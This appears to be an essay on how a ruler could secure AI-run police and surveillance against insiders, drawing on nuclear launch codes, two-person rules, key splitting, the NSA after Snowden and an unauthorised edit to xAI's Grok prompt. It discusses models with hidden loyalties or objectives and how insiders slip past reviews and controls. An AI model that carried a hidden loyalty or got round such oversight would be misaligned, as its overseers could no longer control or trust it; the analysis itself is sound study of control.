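A nuclear weapon should always work when the proper authority orders its use, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem, and American weapons officials speak of the "always/never rule", according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*. The two requirements conflict, because every extra code makes an unauthorised launch harder but can also go wrong when a genuine order arrives.

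Writing in *International Security* in the winter of 1992–93, Feaver distinguished two ways of handling the conflict. Under assertive control, political leaders keep the means of firing to themselves for as long as they can, accepting some risk that the weapons will fail when needed. Under delegative control, officers in the field can fire without further help, and leaders accept some risk that an officer will fire without orders. A later typology adds conditional control, in which, early in a crisis, leaders hand over the ability to fire.

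Feaver expected leaders to choose assertive control if they distrusted their officers, and delegative control if they might have only minutes to react. Arceneaux (2015) reexamined this framework with evidence from South Asia in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*. In a later essay, Arceneaux warns that delegating early in a crisis makes it harder for states to get through it without nuclear use.

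Both of Feaver's considerations apply to a ruler who fears a coup, since he distrusts his officers and a coup can be over in hours. Some states cannot risk having a nuclear force that might "fail impotent" in an extreme crisis, according to the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications). A ruler would face the same problem if his police robots stood idle during a coup because they had not received a code.

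### Permissive action links

By 1960 the United States kept nuclear weapons at bases across Europe, some of them on aircraft that allied pilots would fly. Americans had custody of the weapons, but their control was sometimes weak. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, quotes an account of a visit to airfields in Germany and Turkey. Loaded planes stood ready to take off with a foreign pilot in the cockpit, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot took off without permission, the sentry in Germany said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

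Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy worried that the United States had legally "lost possession" of such weapons, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to allied forces for a time. By 1 May 1962 he had decided to resume, as the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) records. Four weeks later his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sent him a memorandum on fitting the weapons with coded locks. The memorandum, attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), lists four things such a lock might do, each harder than the last:

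1. stop a single psychotic person from setting off a weapon;
2. meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a tense crisis or in battle;
4. make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought existing measures had partly achieved the first aim. The fourth would need weapons that destroyed themselves if anyone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had built those yet. He offered Kennedy five programmes of increasing scope, and on 6 June Kennedy chose the widest, which covered every weapon assigned to NATO, whether American or allied forces held it. It would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

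The military was not keen on the locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they cared more about readiness. Engineers first called the locks "prescribed action links", then changed the name to "permissive action links", which sounded less restrictive.

A permissive action link (PAL) is a device in or attached to a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. Early PALs took a four-digit code, so a thief with unlimited time and attempts would eventually find the right one among the 10,000 possibilities. Later designs therefore lock up after a limited number of wrong tries. With a hypothetical limit of five tries, a thief would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of guessing a four-digit code and a 1 in 200,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code.

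One later model accepted any of six six-digit codes. This raises a thief's chance of guessing a working code to about one in 33,000, but it lets a president release some weapons and keep the rest locked. Anderson explains that this became important in the 1960s and 1970s, when American strategy moved from firing everything at once to a measured response.

Some weapons also have a command disablement system, which lets a custodian who is about to lose the weapon make it inoperable without an explosion. An active protection system does this automatically, by damaging critical parts when it detects someone trying to reach them. The Department of Defense does not fit either system to every weapon.

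Whether a lock makes control assertive depends on who holds the code. Wiesner pointed out that officials could hold it at any level of command, and could give it to the American officer guarding the weapon if circumstances required. The weapon would then be as ready to fire as one without a lock.

### The launch code of zeros

Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman missiles in silos in the United States. In August 1963 the Pentagon put off deciding whether to fit locks to them until it had a feasibility report, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Robert McNamara, defence secretary at the time, later said he had personally seen to it that the missiles got locks.

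*Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) gives a different account. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer until 1974, wrote that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had installed the locks but quietly set them all to zeros, because it worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock delaying an authorised one. Before a launch, crews had to check that nobody had dialled in any digit other than zero. When Blair told McNamara this in January 2004, McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

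The House Armed Services Committee later asked the Pentagon whether the story was true. The Pentagon denied that anyone had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), which relied on *Foreign Policy*'s account of the reply.

Blair (2015) answered with Air Force documents. A 1973 technical manual gives 00000000 as the normal setting of the eight switches on the panel, and its launch checklist has no step for entering a code, only a switch to turn. The checklist of March 1978 includes such a step. Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 attributes the change to a plan to save money by using fewer crews. Each crew would be on duty more often, so the command decided to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift. To make that safe, it had to remove the enabling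 code from the launch centre and send it only with a launch order.

The official history is the best evidence in the dispute. If the command had to take the code out of the launch centres in 1977, the crews presumably had everything they needed to launch before then. The Air Force's denial might be narrowly true if, for example, the zeros were only the switches' resting position and the panel stored the real code elsewhere, but that difference would not have mattered to a crew that wanted to launch.

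The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) criticised Blair on other grounds in *The secret code is 00000000*. He rightly says that Blair confused PALs, which are part of the weapon, with the Minuteman panel, which controlled the missile that carried it. He also says that PALs were meant to deal with the capture of weapons in Europe and had nothing to do with American launch officers. Wiesner's memorandum doesn't support such a sharp division, since its third aim covers American forces as well as allied ones.

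For 36 years after leaving office in 1968, McNamara believed in a safeguard that had not worked during his tenure. He could not see from Washington what numbers a crew in Montana had dialled. A ruler who ordered a lock for his AI systems would have the same difficulty, and would have to rely on the engineers who found the lock a nuisance to tell him whether it was on.

The 1977 change also let Strategic Air Command run the missiles with fewer people, because a code did some of the checking that would otherwise have needed a second person.

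### Britain's submarines

In 1995 the British government declined to tell the House of Lords whether its new Trident missiles would have coded locks (Hansard 1995). In 2007 it disclosed that its nuclear weapons had none. Until Britain withdrew its air-launched bombs in 1998, crews armed them by turning a key in a simple lock like a bicycle's, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK confirms nukes completely operationally independent*. With his crew's support, a British submarine commander can launch Trident missiles without a code from outside the boat, which American crews need.

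British crews are still supposed to wait for an order. *Britain has full operational control over Trident* (Allison) describes a chain of command that ends with the prime minister. The officers keep the arming material in safes on board, with a letter from the prime minister about when to use the weapons. They may need the letter because London could not send a code after an attack had destroyed it. *United Kingdom* (Gower 2019), by John Gower, a retired rear admiral who was the defence ministry's senior nuclear policy officer, describes a communications system with several paths and fallbacks, meant to let the prime minister reach the submarines in any foreseeable circumstances.

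This fits Feaver's account. British leaders have little reason to fear a mutiny in the Royal Navy and good reason to fear a surprise attack that kills them all. No crew is known to have tried to launch without orders, but this is weak evidence that a ruler could manage without locks, because a plotter has little use for a Trident missile at home. He can't occupy a palace with one, and he probably wouldn't want to destroy a capital he hoped to govern. Police drones would be much more useful to him, so a ruler would have more reason to lock those.

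### Signed commands and keys held elsewhere

The nearest equivalent to a launch code for an AI system is a cryptographically signed command. Anderson gives a toy example of how a machine, or a subordinate, can check an order. A commander and his subordinate secretly agree that a genuine order is a number that leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. Even numbers mean "Attack Russia" and odd ones mean "Attack China", so 686 is a genuine order to attack Russia and 349 to attack China. An impostor who guesses has a one in 337 chance of success. But an impostor who has seen a genuine order can change the target by adding or subtracting 337.

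Modern signatures prevent this because each signature depends on the whole message, so changing one word makes the signature invalid. They also solve a second problem with the toy example, where the subordinate knows the secret and could forge his commander's orders. In public-key cryptography, the commander keeps a private key that creates signatures, and every machine has a public key that can only check them. An engineer could then take a drone apart without learning how to command the others.

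Signed commands are already common. Phones and computers check a signature before installing an update, and in September 2025 Google published a protocol for AI agents that shop on someone's behalf, in which the customer's authorisation is a signed record. Small drones use signatures less consistently. MAVLink, a communication protocol many of them use, has offered signing since its second version but leaves it optional, and it relies on a shared secret, as the toy example does.

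A language model can't reliably check whether an order is genuine by reading its instructions, so ordinary software has to do this first and pass on only genuine orders. Developers also train models to give some instructions priority over others, but training only makes obedience likely, so it is not a lock. Even a perfect signature proves only who sent an order and that nobody altered it. It doesn't reveal whether the model carrying out the order has a hidden loyalty.

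A second kind of lock protects the weights. A company can encrypt them and keep the key on a separate device that releases it only to approved machines, so a stolen copy is useless on its own. Many such devices erase their keys when they detect tampering, which makes them the closest parallel to an active protection system. Since its H100 generation, Nvidia has sold data-centre chips with a "confidential computing" mode. A chip in this mode can produce a signed report of what it is and which firmware it runs, and the key holder can refuse to release the key to a machine without an acceptable report. In 2024 Apple announced a related system in which iPhones send AI requests only to servers that can prove they are running software Apple has published for inspection.

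These parts all exist, but AI companies do not seem to have combined them into complete protection for their most capable models. The protection also depends on who can touch the machine. Academic researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from secure hardware they could handle, and data-centre operators handle such hardware every day. Protection against theft also does not restrict people who are already allowed to use the model.

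### Chips that refuse unapproved software

Much consumer hardware already refuses to run software its maker has not approved. An iPhone will not start an operating system without Apple's signature, and Nvidia's chips check the signature on their firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. But a chip that accepts only Nvidia's firmware will still run any AI model its owner gives it. A ruler would want a chip that ran only models he had approved, and such chips are still mostly a proposal.

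In 2024 researchers at RAND described "offline licensing", under which a chip would stop after a certain amount of use unless its owner loaded a new signed licence. A more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would place a secure processor beside each AI chip to check that the chip's work met agreed rules. Both are meant to enforce export controls and international agreements, and applying them to coup-proofing is an inference.

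| Lock | In use by 2026 | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Signed commands | Software updates, purchases by AI agents, some drones | A state whose AI systems all act only on signed orders |
| Keys held elsewhere | Encrypted storage, confidential computing, Apple's AI servers | Complete protection of a leading model's weights |
| Hardware that refuses software | Phones, chip firmware | Chips that run only approved models or need a renewed licence |

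Governments might not welcome such chips from abroad. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chips it sold there had back doors. Nvidia denied it, and said its chips had no kill switches and should not have them. A ruler who bought licensed chips would let a foreign regulator decide each month whether his police could work. The Anthropic shutdown of June 2026 had a similar effect without any lock in the hardware. Anthropic's customers could switch to an older model, but a ruler could not quickly replace 100,000 chips.

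### Who holds the keys

A lock moves trust from the people who hold a weapon to those who design the lock, maintain it and hold the codes. The National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes that enable and launch Minuteman missiles, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. Maintenance teams visit the silos every year to change the codes, which can take 20 hours at a single silo, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Separating the agency's code-makers from the missiles and the crew from the codes is a big improvement on giving the crew both. But the agency's staff are not beyond suspicion either, since Edward Snowden worked there as a contractor.

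Maintenance was a problem from the beginning. Anderson explains that a technician who opened a weapon to replace its power supply might learn the code, so the designers could not use one code for every weapon. They also had to prevent the unlocking of one bomb from revealing the president's master code, which American systems now do with public-key cryptography. An automated state could use the same method, but someone on its staff would still have to generate and install the keys.

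If each insider who could bring a ruler down had a 1 in 1,000 chance of betraying him each year, using locks to cut their number from 20 to three (the lock's designer, its maintainer and the keeper of the keys) would reduce his risk over 20 years from 33 per cent to about 6 per cent. But foreign intelligence services would then know which three people to approach. If that made each of them five times more likely to betray him, the risk would be 26 per cent, and the locks would have reduced it very little.

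A ruler could keep the only key himself, but he would not have time to approve every action with it. If his machines made 10,000 arrests a day and he spent 30 seconds approving each one, he would need 83 hours a day. He would have to sign general rules and let software approve the individual arrests, and whoever maintained that software could decide how the rules applied.

Holding the only key also makes a ruler worth capturing. According to CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and a lock will accept a valid code from someone held at gunpoint. Loyal units freed Manuel Noriega from coup plotters in 1989. If those units had been machines that moved only on his signature, the plotters could have stopped them by keeping him away from his key. He could have signed an order in advance telling the machines to rescue him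 if he was silent for six hours, much as a British prime minister leaves letters for nuclear submarine commanders in case the government is destroyed. But a broken transmitter might then have triggered the rescue when he was in no danger.

Locks also protect less once opened. American controls focus on preventing use before the president authorises it, and the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike, according to War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake*. AI systems might do better than warheads here because a signed order can have an expiry time. For example, a ruler facing a riot could let a police commander use drones in one district until midnight. The drones would need a trustworthy clock, which somebody would have to set.

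## Two-person rules and divided duties

A ruler who locks his AI systems still depends on whoever can change the locks or set their clocks. Organisations that guard money, weapons and secrets have long had the same problem, and they divide the work so that nobody can do the worst damage alone.

### Three ways to divide a job

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together. In an American Minuteman launch centre, the switches are too far apart for one officer to turn them all, and a launch normally also takes a command from a second centre. Even an authorised officer who fully understands the missile can't fire it alone. But each officer has to be able to recognise a wrong step by the other, and the rule doesn't protect against a forged order that convinces them both.

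Separation of duties divides a task so that no one person can complete it alone. A clerk who could add a supplier to the books, approve its invoices and send the money could invent a company and pay himself. Requiring two signatures on the payment might not stop him, because both signatories would be looking at the same false invoice. Having the warehouse confirm that the goods arrived is a better check. Payments can be protected this way because they involve several steps, but a launch crew with a valid order has only one step left, which can't be divided in the same way.

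Compartmentalisation gives each insider only the knowledge his own task needs. Suppose an engineer has to repair the screen that shows a surveillance system's alerts. If he can open the list of people under watch, he can sell it, and a colleague who reviews his code won't notice, because reading a list changes no code. Compartmentalisation would keep the list from him, but he could still hide a fault in the screen's code, which he has to be able to edit.

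All of these rules can apply to a single software change. An engineer writes new instructions for a model, a colleague who did not help write them checks them, two more people release them together, and none of the four can see the intelligence files that the model reads. In a staff of twenty, one such change involves a fifth of the workforce.

### Keys that need several holders

If two people each hold half of a key, the system can be paralysed when either of them falls ill. Adi Shamir and George Blakley solved this problem independently in 1979 by publishing ways to split a secret among n people so that any k of them can recover it and fewer than k learn nothing.

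Shamir's method uses simple geometry. Say the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The person setting up the scheme draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and rises by 3 with each step to the right. At steps 1, 2 and 3 the line has heights of 10, 13 and 16, and each holder gets one of these points. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One holder can't do this, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require three holders, the scheme uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real systems work with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a lone share doesn't reveal even the rough size of the secret.

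The choice of k and n determines how easily the holders can use the key, abuse it or block its use. The table assumes that each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable on a given night and a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning disloyal in a given year, independently of the others.

| Who can use the key | Chance that too few holders are reachable | Yearly chance that enough holders are disloyal to use it | Refusals needed to block it |
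|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Both of two | 19% | 1 in 1 million | 1 |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 3 in 1 million | 2 |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 1 in 100 million | 3 |

A ruler could also hold more than one share. If any three of five shares work the key, and he holds two while three officials hold one each, he needs only one official to agree. Kidnapping him would be less useful than kidnapping a ruler who holds the only key, because the kidnapper would also need an official. The three officials could act together if he died, but they could also do so while he was alive. He could prevent that only by making his own shares indispensable, which would bring back the problem of what happens when he dies.

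The key is vulnerable when the holders combine their shares, because whoever runs the machine that combines them could copy the whole key. Newer methods let the holders sign an order jointly without ever assembling the key.

The holders also have to turn up. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names, needs at least three of seven key holders at the ceremonies where it uses the key that vouches for the top of that system. In February 2020 it had to postpone a ceremony because a safe would not open. Two months later the pandemic kept the holders at home, so some of them sent their keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video. Everyone involved seems to have acted properly, but for one afternoon the staff had custody of keys the scheme was meant to keep from them. A plotter who wanted the same access would have a reason to cause an emergency.

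### When two insiders agree

The two-person rule protects a ruler best when disloyal people cannot find each other. Suppose each of 20 insiders has a 1 in 1,000 chance of betraying him in a given year, independently of the rest. They form 190 possible pairs, and the chance that both members of a given pair betray him in the same year is one in a million, so the yearly chance of two traitors is about 0.02 per cent. Over 20 years it is about 0.4 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if one traitor is enough.

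But a traitor who needed a partner would presumably look for one. The chance that at least one of the 20 turns traitor in a given year is about 2 per cent. If he can recruit a partner one time in ten, the yearly risk is 0.2 per cent, ten times the figure for two independent traitors. Over 20 years it comes to about 4 per cent. That is still far below the 33 per cent risk without the rule, so the rule is worth having, but nearly all the remaining risk comes from recruitment.

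How often a traitor can recruit a partner depends on whether the colleagues who refuse also report him. Suppose he approaches colleagues one after another, and each has a 10 per cent chance of joining him, a 50 per cent chance of reporting him, and a 40 per cent chance of refusing and keeping quiet. He finds a partner before anyone reports him about 17 per cent of the time. If the chance of reporting falls to 10 per cent, he succeeds about half the time, even though his colleagues are no more likely to join him. The ruler's risk over 20 years then rises from about 6 per cent to about 18 per cent.

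A small, close-knit crew weakens the two-person rule. People who have worked side by side for years are less likely to turn each other in. At Malmstrom Air Force Base, for example, roughly two in five launch officers kept quiet about cheating on tests. Longtime colleagues are also less likely to check each other's work. Even a loyal engineer who has watched a friend make 500 harmless edits will probably approve the next one without reading it.

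One advantage of familiarity is that friends notice when somebody starts drinking or stops sleeping. Ideally, though, partners would know each other's work thoroughly but hardly know each other personally. A large organisation can come close to this by drawing crews at random from different sites. In a staff of twenty, a traitor who had won over one colleague would wait about 19 shifts, on average, for a random draw to pair them. The wait gives his recruit time to lose his nerve, but it is less than a month if they work every day.

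### What the NSA did after Snowden

Edward Snowden was a system administrator at the National Security Agency (NSA), which already used compartments. They did little to stop him from leaking. Schneier, in *Protecting Against Leakers*, explains that his job gave him access to many of the agency's computers and everything on them. The compartments kept people who read the secrets out of one another's material, but they did not keep out the people who maintained the computers.

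In 2014 the NSA told Congress that a civilian colleague had unwittingly helped Snowden by typing a password at his computer, where Snowden captured it. Snowden had already denied stealing passwords.

The agency's director, General Keith Alexander, announced two remedies. One was a two-person rule, which required at least two people to be present to access certain data. The other was to cut about 90 per cent of the agency's roughly 1,000 system administrators by automating their work. Alexander said the agency had been using people for things "machines are probably better at doing", according to the Reuters report reprinted in Equipo Nizkor's *NSA to cut system administrators by 90 percent to limit data access* (2013). The plan predated the leaks, which sped it up. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the cuts would come over several years as the agency moved to a cloud system.

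Schneier (2013) immediately objected to the plan in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*. He doubted that any administrator believed a machine could do 90 per cent of the job, and pointed out that computer systems need trusted people to run them. But he agreed with the plan's aim, and two weeks later he called limiting the number of trusted people the best defence available.

Schneier also thought that Snowden's superior would have caught him in time if the superior had received a notice of every file Snowden downloaded. That seems optimistic. By the Defense Department's count, Snowden copied about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013. His superior would have received around 5,000 notices a day, more than anyone could read. He might have noticed the total, but only if he knew how many files an honest administrator moved.

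The NSA drew up 40 security measures, which its director wanted finished by June 2015, and that month it told Congress that 34 were complete. In August 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General reported on seven that the auditors considered especially important. The agency had carried out two of them properly, by designing a new system of graded access for administrators and identifying who its administrators were. It had partly carried out another two, two-person access to data centres and a stricter login for administrators. It had not effectively carried out the last three, which were to monitor what privileged users did, reduce their number, and reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media.

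At three of the four sites they visited, the auditors found server racks unlocked, which weakens a rule that people must enter the room in pairs. The agency could not show how many privileged users it had before Snowden, because it had kept the figure in a manual spreadsheet that it no longer had. It took privileged access away from some users, made them apply to get it back, and reported the result as a reduction, but the number then rose steadily. The published audit redacts the figures and covers privileged users in general, so it does not show how many administrators' posts the agency automated, but the group that Alexander wanted to shrink seems to have grown.

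The agency replied that it had made extensive progress in a short time and had relied on several layers of defence because no single measure could remove the threat. It was also working quickly after a serious breach. Those are fair points, and the auditors accepted that nobody can eliminate the risk from insiders, but they thought the agency could have done more and blamed its lack of an overall strategy.

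The NSA's inspector general found in 2018 that the agency had still not properly implemented two-person access for data centres and equipment rooms, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn't Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). Defense One (2019) reported the same gap a year later. In its report for the six months to March 2020, the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2020) described an overseas site where inspectors thought a two-person access problem needed immediate attention, though the site fixed it within that period.

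The NSA had a huge budget, strong motives and the world's attention, yet six years after announcing a two-person rule it had not fully put one in place. A dictator could punish laxity more harshly, but he would still need honest inspectors to find it, and the NSA's inspectors reported to people outside the data centres.

### The unauthorised change to Grok

Writing instructions for an AI system takes much less access than Snowden had. On 14 May 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users on the social network X, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every question. According to the company's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain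 Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, the change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

xAI already had a review process for such changes, and whoever made this one got round it. The company reversed the change, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports, and promised that employees would no longer be able to edit the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's prompts so that the public could comment on each alteration. It set up a team to watch round the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

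The only account from inside the company is xAI's own. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) notes that xAI did not disclose who was responsible or how the person avoided the review. The change looks like the work of one insider, but outsiders can't rule out that this person had help or a superior's approval. xAI had given the same explanation in February, when Grok briefly left out sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) links the two incidents. If xAI tightened its review after the first, that did not prevent the second.

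The incident supports the fear that one person can alter every copy of an AI system at once. It is much weaker evidence that he could get away with it, because users noticed within hours. Grok answers in public, and the change made it behave absurdly. An edit that told a surveillance system to ignore one general's phone calls would produce no odd answers, and the public would not see the system's output anyway.

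A ruler would not want to publish the prompt either, because anyone who read his surveillance system's instructions would learn what it looks for. He would have to rely on the review, and he would want software to enforce it, so that new instructions took effect only with two people's signatures. He could also use the signatures to find out who had approved a bad edit.

A review also stops only changes that the organisation itself does not want, and two reviewers who share a mistaken idea will both approve it. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler, and xAI attributed this to an update in code that fed the bot, without calling the update unauthorised.

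### Too few people to divide the work

A post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. At 40 hours each, that requires a little over four people, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. A two-person rule doubles this to ten. A staff of twenty could therefore cover two such posts, but an automated state has seven kinds of job to fill. Running the data centres and authorising force need constant cover, though some other jobs, like training a new model, can wait until morning. Schneier estimates that two-person control can double personnel costs, but a ruler may find the money more easily than the people, since the second person has to understand what the first is doing.

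Managers who are short of staff tend to cut back on checks. In an audit of the NSA's 2019 finances, outside accountants suggested that limited resources may have led managers to assign fewer people to some internal controls. They also found that the agency had not adequately tested the safeguards it relied on where one person held duties that should have been separate. The NSA employs tens of thousands of people. Suppose a staff of twenty included only three model trainers. If one were on holiday and another in hospital, nobody would be left to check the third, and the ruler would have to stop the work or waive the two-person rule.

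An AI system could act as the second person. It would check every edit at any hour and would have no friendship with the engineer. Software companies already use AI models to review code. But the reviewer, like any system that watches the staff, would need maintainers who had no part in the work it checked, so the ruler would again need more people.

Dividing knowledge into compartments keeps a small staff from understanding the whole operation. During the Second World War the US Army did not tell most workers at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee plant that enriched uranium for the atomic bomb, what they were making. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a colleague, Emilio Segrè, visited the plant and found people handling uranium dissolved in water who did not know that enough of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Los Alamos had to persuade the army to let Feynman explain the physics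 before the plant could store the material safely. The secrecy may have limited what spies could learn at Oak Ridge, but it also left the workers unaware of the danger.

An automated state could make the same mistake with its auditors. In experiments by Marks and colleagues, the teams that found a model's hidden objective were those that could examine its training data. A ruler who kept that data from his auditors, on the grounds that they did not need it, would be protecting anyone who had tampered with it. When a model misbehaves, the cause might lie in the data, the instructions or the machines, so somebody has to be able to inspect all three, and that person would have the kind of access Snowden had. The ruler could instead let two people each see half the system, but then neither would be likely to find a fault that showed only when the halves were examined together.

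## Surveillance of security personnel by their own services

A ruler with too few people to split every job among several of them can have them watched instead. The secret police of the Soviet Union, East Germany and Iraq all spent much of their effort watching their own countries' armed personnel, using similar methods.

### Spies in the barracks

The Cheka, the first Soviet secret police, placed "special departments" inside the Red Army during the Civil War. Its successor, the KGB, kept them under what became its Third Chief Directorate. A KGB officer attached to a regiment wore army uniform and lived among the men he watched, but reported to the KGB, not to the regiment's commander. He recruited informers among the soldiers, and the army could not see what they told him.

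East Germany copied the arrangement. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the secret police's files, the Stasi's Main Department I watched the defence ministry, the army and the border troops. Inside the army it was called "Administration 2000", and its men called themselves liaison officers. They did not take orders from the army's leaders or answer to them. Each section used the designation of the unit it watched, and many had offices in that unit's headquarters. They also hunted Western spies, which gave them a legitimate reason to be there.

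East German border guards were a special worry because their work gave them a chance to escape. They patrolled in pairs, and commanders kept changing the pairs so that no two men would trust each other enough to flee together. Well over a thousand guards still fled west after the Berlin Wall went up in 1961.

In Iraq this work fell largely to the Special Security Organization, which had about 5,000 members and which Saddam Hussein's son Qusay came to run. It protected the president and watched the Republican Guard and the other security agencies. The historian Joseph Sassoon, who drew on captured party and security files for *Saddam Hussein's Ba'th Party* (2011), writes that investigators checked a recruit's extended family and that an officer needed permission to marry, which depended partly on who the bride's relatives were.

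In June 1996 Iraqi intelligence broke up a CIA-backed conspiracy and arrested more than a hundred officers. Some came from the Republican Guard and the Special Republican Guard, the units Saddam had screened most carefully. Surveillance exposed the plot, but knowing they were watched had not deterred these men from joining it.

Surveillance could also miss a mutineer entirely. The Soviet party's own overseers in the armed forces, the political officers, were responsible for the men's loyalty. In November 1975 Valery Sablin, the political officer of the warship *Storozhevoy*, locked up his captain and took the ship out of Riga, hoping to set off a revolution. The authorities learned of the mutiny when another officer got off the ship and raised the alarm.

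### What coup-proofing costs a secret police force

Rulers who fear a coup tend to split up their security services as well as their armies. The political scientist Sheena Greitens argues in *Dictators and their Secret Police* that this protects rulers from their officers but leaves them less informed about everyone else. Guarding against a coup requires several competing services staffed from a narrow group, while guarding against a popular uprising requires a single service recruited widely enough to gather information throughout society. Rulers cannot fully do both, so they face a choice that Greitens calls the coercive dilemma, and they design their services for whichever threat looks larger when they take power.

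Many authoritarian rulers choose to guard against coups, and they have reason to. By the political scientist Milan Svolik's count, coups removed about two-thirds of the authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, while popular uprisings removed only about a tenth.

Greitens classes Saddam's Iraq as fragmented, with four main internal agencies, several armed forces beside the army, and nobody below the ruler to coordinate them. East Germany after 1953 is classed as unitary. Fragmented services collect worse intelligence because rivals withhold information from each other and because agents from a small, isolated group have few friends among the people they watch. They are also more violent. An agent who does not know which of 500 villagers is hiding weapons may arrest them all, and one who is competing for the ruler's favour has little reason to hold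 back.

Lisa Blaydes uses captured Iraqi files in *State of Repression* (2018) to describe a regime that knew its Sunni heartland much better than the Kurdish north and Shia south. Where it could not identify individual opponents, it punished whole communities.

Greitens calculates that East Germany had one security officer for every 166 people, or one for every 67 including informers, while Iraq had one for every 5,090. The Iraqi count probably omits many officers, since it implies a total of about 4,000 in a country of roughly 20 million, and the Special Security Organization alone employed more than that. Even if the true number were ten times higher, East Germany would still have had about three times as many officers per person.

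AI might reduce the drawbacks of dividing security services into rival agencies, since software could compare reports from agencies that refuse to speak to each other. The person running that software would then know more than any one agency.

### Paying a protector not to misuse his power

A ruler also has to give his watchers a budget, and they decide how much of it to spend on protecting him. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski 2018) models that decision. The ruler sets aside part of the state's resources for security and promises his security chief a share of the rest. The regime's chance of survival equals the fraction of the state's resources that the chief actually spends on protection. If the regime falls, both men get nothing.

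The chief can misuse the budget by keeping the money, which is corruption, or by spending it to gain influence over the ruler and so take a larger share of the rewards of power, which Dragu and Przeworski call politics.

If the state has 90 units to spend and the chief can divert money only to politics, the formulas in the *Appendix for "Preventive Repression"* imply that the ruler should spend 30 on protection and promise the chief 20 of the remaining 60. The chief could divert 9 units from protection to politics, which would raise his share from 20 to 26. But it would also cut the regime's chance of survival from 33 to 23 per cent, so he would get 6.1 units on average instead of 6.7. He therefore spends the whole budget on protection. The 20 units are the value of the power he has over the ruler because he protects him.

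This bargain changes if the chief can steal from the budget and values stolen money as much as pay. The ruler then has to shrink the budget to deter theft. He now spends 22.5 on protection and pays the chief 22.5. Nobody steals, but the regime's chance of survival drops to 25 per cent and both men are worse off on average. Dragu and Przeworski conclude that a ruler is safer with a guard who is tempted only by influence.

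If this carries over to an automated state, an engineer who wants influence over the ruler should worry him less than one who could sell the AI model's weights. But this model leaves out the danger that most coup-proofing is meant to prevent, because the chief in it can't take the ruler's place.

It also assumes that the chief would lose all his gains if the regime fell. *Strength in Numbers* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024) instead lets him keep some of his wealth, perhaps because it is abroad, and assumes that the ruler can neither see nor punish his diversion of funds. If a budget would give the regime a 60 per cent chance of survival when a fully competent chief spent all of it on security, the paper's formula implies that a chief who would lose everything with the ruler spends half on security and keeps the rest. One who would keep a fifth of his wealth spends 29 per cent, and one who would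 keep two-fifths spends nothing. An engineer whose skills foreign companies would pay for is in much the same position as a chief with money abroad.

Dragu and Gieczewski apply their argument to the Stasi, the most thorough surveillance service of its time, which grew throughout the 1980s. On 8 October 1989 its minister, Erich Mielke, ordered the mass arrests set out in a contingency plan, but local offices ignored the order. Dragu and Gieczewski blame corruption and similar failings. It seems at least as likely that the local officers thought the regime was finished, especially since Moscow had made clear that it would not send troops to save it.

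### The last watcher

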